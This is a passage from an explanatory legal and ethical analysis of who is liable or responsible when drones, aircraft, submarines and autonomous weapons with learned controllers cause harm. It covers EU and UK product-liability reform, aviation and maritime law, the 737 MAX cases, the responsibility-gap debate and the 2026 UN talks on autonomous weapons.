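The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) removes much of this uncertainty. It treats software as a product, including stand-alone programs, online software services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). In an EU country, the pedestrian could therefore claim against both the drone's maker and the software supplier without proving that either was careless.

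A manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates that it supplies or approves after the sale, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. Under the directive's recitals, a product that is substantially changed by an update or continued learning is treated as newly placed on the market. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability just because an adaptive controller learned its dangerous behaviour after delivery.

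The directive also deals with evidence. An injured person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. Here that could mean the flight logs, both sets of weights and the supplier's test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury; or
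- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

A further presumption may matter more for neural networks. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can presume the causal link in the same way. Even if every network counts as excessively complex, the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely. A replay in which the system hits the pedestrian only when it runs the new weights would probably help to show this. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

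According to the European Parliament, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) gives the same date as the deadline for EU countries and Northern Ireland to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, claimants there generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. A drone sold before that date stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

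The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. This leaves a gap, because the product liability directive covers only damage caused by defects and compensates only individuals, not companies. If the drone wrecked a company's greenhouse, the company would have to rely on national law.

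### Reform in Great Britain

The directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Law Commission published the aviation report from its *Aviation autonomy* project on 20 May 2026. The Commission concluded that strict liability would continue to work for uncrewed aircraft and left product liability to a separate review. The government has six months from publication to give an interim response and a year to give a full one.

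The separate review produced a consultation paper on 8 October 2026. Its proposals would extend product liability to software and AI systems, and to their developers. Weightmans' *Product Liability Shake Up On The Horizon* (2026) reports that one of the review's questions was whether claimants and their experts find it too hard to show that opaque software is defective.

The Commission's proposal differs from the EU's. When evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. In the drone case, the maker could accept the defect and start from £100,000, or try to prove the update safe and risk paying the full £200,000. This might settle cases cheaply, but a victim with a good claim could lose half of it because the defendant's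 software is hard to understand.

The British proposals would also exclude connected digital services, such as a cloud service that a device depends on, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). This could lead to disputes over whether a network that steers a drone from a remote server is an AI system or a connected service. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) says the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

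### Who has to explain the network

The learned controller makes almost no difference for the pedestrian in England. She would recover the same £200,000 from the delivery company if an engineer had written the faulty rule by hand. Her nationality, the controller's weights and the maker's training methods are irrelevant to her claim.

The company's insurer then faces the problems of proof described above. Section 76 entitles the company to recover its payment from anyone else legally liable for the same damage, and the insurer can bring that claim in the company's name, but it has to prove negligence or a defect. If it has a 40% chance of recovering £200,000 from the software supplier, the claim is worth £80,000 on average. If the experts needed to replay and retrain the network cost £150,000, the insurer will probably not bring it. The claim would be worthwhile if the same expert work could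 be used for ten similar accidents.

Strict liability therefore compensates the victim well but may put little pressure on the company that trained the network. Operators can partly correct this by contract, for example by requiring suppliers to pay for accidents that follow an update or to hand over test records. A small operator may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

In a state that requires proof of negligence, the same network could determine whether the victim gets any compensation. She would have to pay for the experts herself, and might lose for lack of evidence even if the update was careless. For civilian aircraft, then, a learned controller mainly makes proof harder, which can change the result where the victim has the burden of proof.

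### Passenger claims

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which British law extends to domestic flights, makes the airline liable if an accident on board kills or injures a passenger. The Convention does not require the aircraft to have a pilot, and the Law Commission considers that it applies to uncrewed aircraft.

The airline must pay up to a set limit even if it was not at fault. The limit was 128,821 SDRs in early 2024 and rose internationally to 151,880 SDRs, or roughly £160,000, at the end of that year. The airline can avoid paying anything above the limit by proving that neither it nor its staff or agents were negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame.

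Suppose a learned controller injures a passenger whose losses come to £1 million. The airline must pay the first £160,000 whether or not it was at fault. To avoid paying the other £840,000, it has to prove that it used the controller carefully, or that the company that trained the controller was solely at fault. Because the airline has the burden of proof, the network's opacity helps the passenger.

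The convention restricts claims against the airline but does not protect the aircraft's maker. Families of people killed in the 737 MAX crashes sued Boeing, and in 2021 the company accepted liability for the deaths on the Ethiopian flight. The families therefore did not have to prove a defect in MCAS, and the remaining cases could focus on the amount of compensation. A maker that trusted its learned controller might be less willing to accept liability.

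People on the ground can claim under section 76 for purely psychiatric illness, which courts have generally not accepted as "bodily injury" under the convention that covers passengers.

### Whether an underwater vehicle is a ship

The aviation rules do not apply underwater. If a submersible hits a ship or a diver, the victim normally has to prove negligence, and the details depend on whether the vehicle counts as a ship.

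Legal definitions of a ship or vessel may not cover every uncrewed submarine. Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a ship to include "every description of vessel used in navigation". American law defines a vessel as a craft that can be used for transport on water, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court excluded a floating home because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or things. A large uncrewed submarine with a payload bay would probably pass that test, but a small glider that carries only its own sensors might not.

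| Issue | If the vehicle is a ship | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Owners share losses according to each vessel's fault | Ordinary negligence rules apply |
| Salvage | A rescuer can claim a reward | A rescuer can usually still claim, because the 1989 Salvage Convention covers other property too |
| Limit on liability | The owner can usually cap the total it pays | No cap, unless the vehicle counts as part of its support ship |

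Suppose a survey vehicle collides with a fishing boat, causing £900,000 of damage to the boat and £100,000 to itself. If the vehicle was 70% at fault, its owner owes £630,000 and the boat's owner owes £30,000, so the vehicle's owner pays the difference of £600,000. Deciding each side's share of the fault is the hard part when the vehicle has a learned controller.

American courts could make this easier for the fishing boat, because they require the owner of a ship that broke a safety regulation to prove that the breach could not have caused the collision. The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and nobody has established that a network monitoring sonar and camera data satisfies this. An operator whose vehicle counts as a vessel might therefore have to disprove causation before anyone examined how well the network steered.

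A cap on liability can save the owner far more than the vehicle is worth. An international convention that Britain applies sets the standard limit for property claims against a ship of up to 2,000 tons at 1.51 million SDRs, or about £1.6 million, though countries may set different limits for very small ships. If a learned controller steered a vehicle into a seabed cable and caused £10 million of damage, the owner would save more than £8 million by showing that the vehicle was a ship.

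An owner loses the cap on its liability if it personally caused the damage, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. Ordinary carelessness in training the controller would not meet that test, but launching a vehicle after simulations had repeatedly shown it hitting cables might meet it.

### The glider that China seized

The best-known dispute over the status of an underwater vehicle began in 2016, when the Chinese navy took a US Navy glider that had no learned controller. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States". China described it as an unidentified device that its sailors had picked up to protect shipping, and returned it five days later.

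The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives warships on the high seas complete immunity from other states, but defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. A glider has neither, so it is not a warship under this definition. If it counts as a ship, it could still have the immunity of ships that a government uses only for non-commercial purposes. If it is only equipment, it remains American property, and China would have needed a legal reason to take it.

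Salvage would have been a weak reason for seizing the glider, because it was waiting to be collected, was not obviously in danger, and the American crew asked for it back. A rescuer who ignores an owner's reasonable refusal of help generally earns no reward. But no court ruled on the seizure, and China's return of the glider does not show that it accepted the American argument. Navies therefore still cannot be sure that other states will treat their larger uncrewed submarines as ships.

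### Military vehicles and their makers

People injured by military vehicles face legal obstacles that people injured by civilian drones do not. Under state immunity, courts generally will not hear claims about another country's military acts. Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 allows some claims against foreign states for injuries in the UK, but not claims over the acts of foreign armed forces stationed there.

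Governments also limit claims in their own courts. The families in the Brouse case could sue because the US Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by government employees. The Act does not allow claims for strict liability, as the US Supreme Court held in 1972 in a case about sonic booms from military aircraft. If an uncrewed Air Force jet crashed into a house in New Jersey, the homeowner would have to prove negligence, although the owner of a private drone would be liable even without negligence.

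The Act also excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime, and claims about decisions that involve policy judgement. The last exclusion could protect a decision to fly a learned controller before anyone has fully analysed it. A senior official who formally accepts the risk of doing so may be making the kind of judgement that courts will not review.

The victim might then sue the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a Marine helicopter that had crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot survived the impact but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury had awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

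1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Officials cannot read and approve a network's weights as they can the drawings of an escape hatch, and the contract may specify only results, such as staying 1,000 feet from other aircraft. A court could reasonably decide that a performance target is not a precise specification of the design. The contractor would have a stronger case if the government had reviewed the training data, the scoring formula and the test results, and had approved one frozen version. Each update would weaken the defence unless the government approved it too. An adaptive controller would be even harder to defend, since it could change after every approval.

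The second condition, conformity with the specification, also causes problems. If the specification requires 1,000 feet of separation and the network lets it fall to 600, the aircraft did not conform and the defence fails, even if nobody can explain the mistake.

The third condition depends on what the contractor actually knew. The Supreme Court included it so that contractors would not gain by hiding risks, but it still gives them a reason not to look for risks. A contractor that runs a million stress tests and finds a fatal fault must report it or lose the defence, while one that runs only a thousand may find nothing to report. The government can remove this incentive by writing the stress tests into the contract and requiring the contractor to report all the results.

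## Responsibility of pilots, commanders, makers and states

In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, because the ship's crew mistook the climbing Airbus for an attacking fighter. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. No officer faced a court martial, and nobody answered for the decision to fire, which would have meant explaining it and accepting blame or punishment if it was a bad one. The ship's weapons system was conventional, but philosophers have argued since 2004 over whether learning machines will cause deaths for which no person can fairly answer.

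### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their arguments combine into one:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine can act in ways that its programmers, makers, owners and operators could neither control nor foresee.
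3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Sparrow imagined an aircraft whose AI decides to bomb soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could pick wrong targets, and the commanding officer did not choose this target. Sparrow added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong. Campaigners still rely on the link between control and responsibility. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told UN delegates in March that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over a weapon.

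The premise about foresight is strongest for adaptive controllers, which were Matthias's main concern. It is weaker for a frozen controller, because developers can test the exact version that will go into service. They can estimate how often it will make mistakes, even though they cannot predict which inputs will cause them.

### Replies to the argument

Many critics place responsibility on the decision to deploy. Suppose a navy's uncrewed submarine uses a frozen network to tell warships from civilian ships, and tests show that it mistakes a civilian ship for a warship once in 10,000 sightings. On a patrol with 200 such sightings, the chance of at least one mistake is

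1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The officer who orders the patrol knows the risk, though not which ship is in danger. If the navy had tested the network on only 300 sightings and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, and the chance of a mistake on the patrol as high as 87%. An officer who ordered the patrol on that evidence would have to answer for not finding out more. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that armies should set a tolerable failure rate for such weapons, as engineers do for bridges.

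Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that an officer is responsible for artillery shells that miss, but thought that holding the officer responsible became less fair the more a machine chose its own targets. His argument has some force for a machine that could weigh reasons for attacking, but a frozen network that sorts sonar contacts into categories is much more like an artillery shell.

Responsibility can also be shared, although each person's part may look too small to matter. An inquiry can still identify each person's part, as the 2009 review of the Nimrod crash did. It named and criticised ten people from the Ministry of Defence and two contractors, eight over the aircraft's safety case and two senior officers over budget cuts and reorganisation.

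Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. One objection is that agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, but navies already do something similar. Under US Navy regulations, a commanding officer has "absolute" responsibility for a ship, and matching authority. In 2005 the crewed submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain that was missing from the chart in use, though other charts on board showed a hazard nearby. One sailor died. The Navy reprimanded the captain and removed him from command, but did not prosecute him. An officer can be held responsible in this way without proof of a crime, but this is fair only if the officer could have refused to sail or changed the route.

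Daniel Tigard and others deny that learning machines create a special responsibility gap. Large organisations have long built machines that no single person fully understands, and people have found ways to hold one another accountable for the results. The 737 MAX prosecutions described below partly support this view, because nobody was convicted even though engineers could read every line of the software.

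### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her main cases is Air France 447, whose pilots had to take over from failing automation at a difficult moment.

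In March 2018 an Uber test car that used machine learning killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not brake in time. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

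The driver had done something wrong, so she was not purely a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the job of watching a system that usually worked, which people are known to do badly. Elish's point applies most clearly when a company keeps a human supervisor mainly to have somebody formally in charge.

### The duties of pilots

American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The responsibility is fair because it comes with this authority, which a pilot still has when using an autopilot that can be disconnected. If a network moves the elevator 50 times a second close to the ground, the pilot legally keeps the authority but has no time to use it. If the aircraft then crashes, it is fair to hold the pilot responsible for choosing to engage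 the network so close to the ground, but not for the command that caused the crash.

The FAA puts a similar duty on the remote pilot of a small drone. The pilot must be able to direct the drone and must make sure it would not endanger people if the pilot lost control for any reason. The pilot can meet the second requirement only before take-off, by choosing a route away from people or a drone with a safe fallback. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for longer drone flights that would move much of the responsibility from individual pilots to the operating company. This suits fleets with learned controllers, since the company decides which software to install and how many drones each person watches.

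### The 737 MAX prosecutions

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training for the 737 MAX. They had concealed that MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes, could act at much lower speeds than the group believed. The group therefore left MCAS out of its report on training. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to defer prosecution. About a tenth of that, $243.6 million, was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines.

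The department charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. His lawyers said he was a scapegoat and that engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

The case against Boeing lasted longer. In 2024 the department found that the company had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. In November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the department's request, after a new settlement worth $1.1 billion. Neither prosecution over the crashes, which killed 346 people, produced a conviction.

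Both cases were about what people had told a regulator, and prosecutors did not charge anyone with killing the passengers or with designing MCAS badly. A similar case over a learned controller might concern a developer who used a test set for training and then assured the regulator that it was independent. A prosecutor could prove this from emails and file records, without having to explain the controller's weights.

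### Protecting honest reports

Aviation relies on people to report their own mistakes, and they are less likely to do so if they expect punishment. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. European law has a similar principle, "just culture", which protects honest mistakes consistent with a person's training but not gross negligence.

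Such reports could be especially useful for learned controllers. Suppose a drone swerves towards a pavement, misses everyone and flies on. The remote pilot may be the only person who noticed, and may also have been too slow to stop it. A pilot who expects to lose their job over the incident will keep quiet, and the developer will not know that the network needs retraining. Protecting the pilot need not protect the company, because a manager who ignored twenty such reports could be grossly negligent.

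### Command and state responsibility

In war, a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes that subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, this applies if the commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a network cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent. The commander can still be personally guilty of a crime, for example by launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. But a commander who knows there is a 2% chance that a submarine will hit a civilian ship does not know that it will hit one. National military law can fill some of this gap. American service members, for example, can be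 punished for neglecting their duties even if they intended no harm.

State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. If a country's armed forces break international law, the country owes reparation, whether a sailor or a network chose the target. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), confirmed that this rule covers autonomous weapons. Collecting reparation is much harder. Iran took the *Vincennes* case to the International Court of Justice in 1989 and settled it seven years later, before the court ruled on who was at fault.

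### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The rule applies whether or not the weapon has any learned components. It does not cover steering alone, so an unarmed submarine with a learned depth controller falls outside it.

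Under the directive, an officer can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, and no one has to approve each shot. If the weapon can't complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

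The directive's current edition dates from January 2023. OpenAI's agreement with the department, which the company published in part in February 2026, still cited it. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires it to report any change to Congress within 30 days. The directive is an internal rule, so it helps to decide which officials are responsible for a weapon but gives victims no right to sue.

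### The UN talks of 2026

The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, rejected the idea of a responsibility gap, stating that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". It also called for a responsible human chain of command and for measures to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission by learning during operation.

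The group adopted its final report in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But states including Russia and the United States weakened it, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Learned controllers often lack these qualities, which investigators would need to work out who was at fault. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how to exercise human judgment. Turkey said on the last day, according to an automatic UN transcript, that the text does not require constant direct human control.

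The review conference in November had to decide what to do next. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia had already argued, in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

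The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). The talks have therefore produced shared language about responsibility, but no new legal duty for commanders or manufacturers.

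### A submarine that is out of contact

Suppose the submarine in the earlier example leaves on a ten-day patrol with orders to sink enemy warships in a set area. One frozen network identifies ships, another chooses the course, and a conventional autopilot holds the depth. On the sixth day, with no link to shore, the submarine torpedoes a civilian survey ship.

| View | Who answers for the attack | What the answer depends on |
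|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Possibly nobody | Whether anyone could have foreseen or controlled the mistake |
| Decision to deploy | The officer who ordered the patrol | What the tests showed, and whether the officer checked |
| Shared responsibility | The officer, testers, maker and approving officials | Who knew about the risk and could have reduced it |
| Acceptance in advance | The officer who signed for the patrol | Whether that officer could have refused or changed it |
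| No special gap | The same people as for a faulty conventional weapon | Ordinary records of design, testing and orders |
| Moral crumple zone | Not the operator on duty ashore, who is the likeliest scapegoat | Whether the operator had a link and time to act |
| Command responsibility | A commander, if a human subordinate committed a crime | What the commander knew or should have known |
| State responsibility | The state that sent the submarine | Whether the attack broke international law |

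The deployment view fits this case best, because people made all their decisions before the submarine dived. They chose the area, the length of the patrol, the permitted targets and what the submarine should do in uncertain cases. If sightings were spread evenly, a five-day patrol would have halved the 2% risk. A rule to hold fire whenever a contact looked unlike the training data might have reduced it further. The operator ashore could not make either change on the sixth day.

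The wording of the order matters too. During the UN talks, the expert group's chair distinguished between a particular formation identified by military staff and a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects. A submarine sent after one identified group of ships could fall outside the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon, while one sent to find any enemy warship would fall within it. Similarly, under the original 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost its link was not allowed to attack targets that an operator had not already selected.

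An adaptive network would strengthen the responsibility-gap argument, because by the sixth day the submarine might be running a version that nobody had tested. But someone would still have decided to send a weapon that could change while nobody could check it.

If the submarine sank with its logs, investigators might be unable to tell whether the network misidentified the ship, a sensor failed or an officer entered the wrong area. Prosecutors would struggle to prove a case against any individual, but the state could still owe reparation if other evidence showed that its submarine had fired unlawfully.
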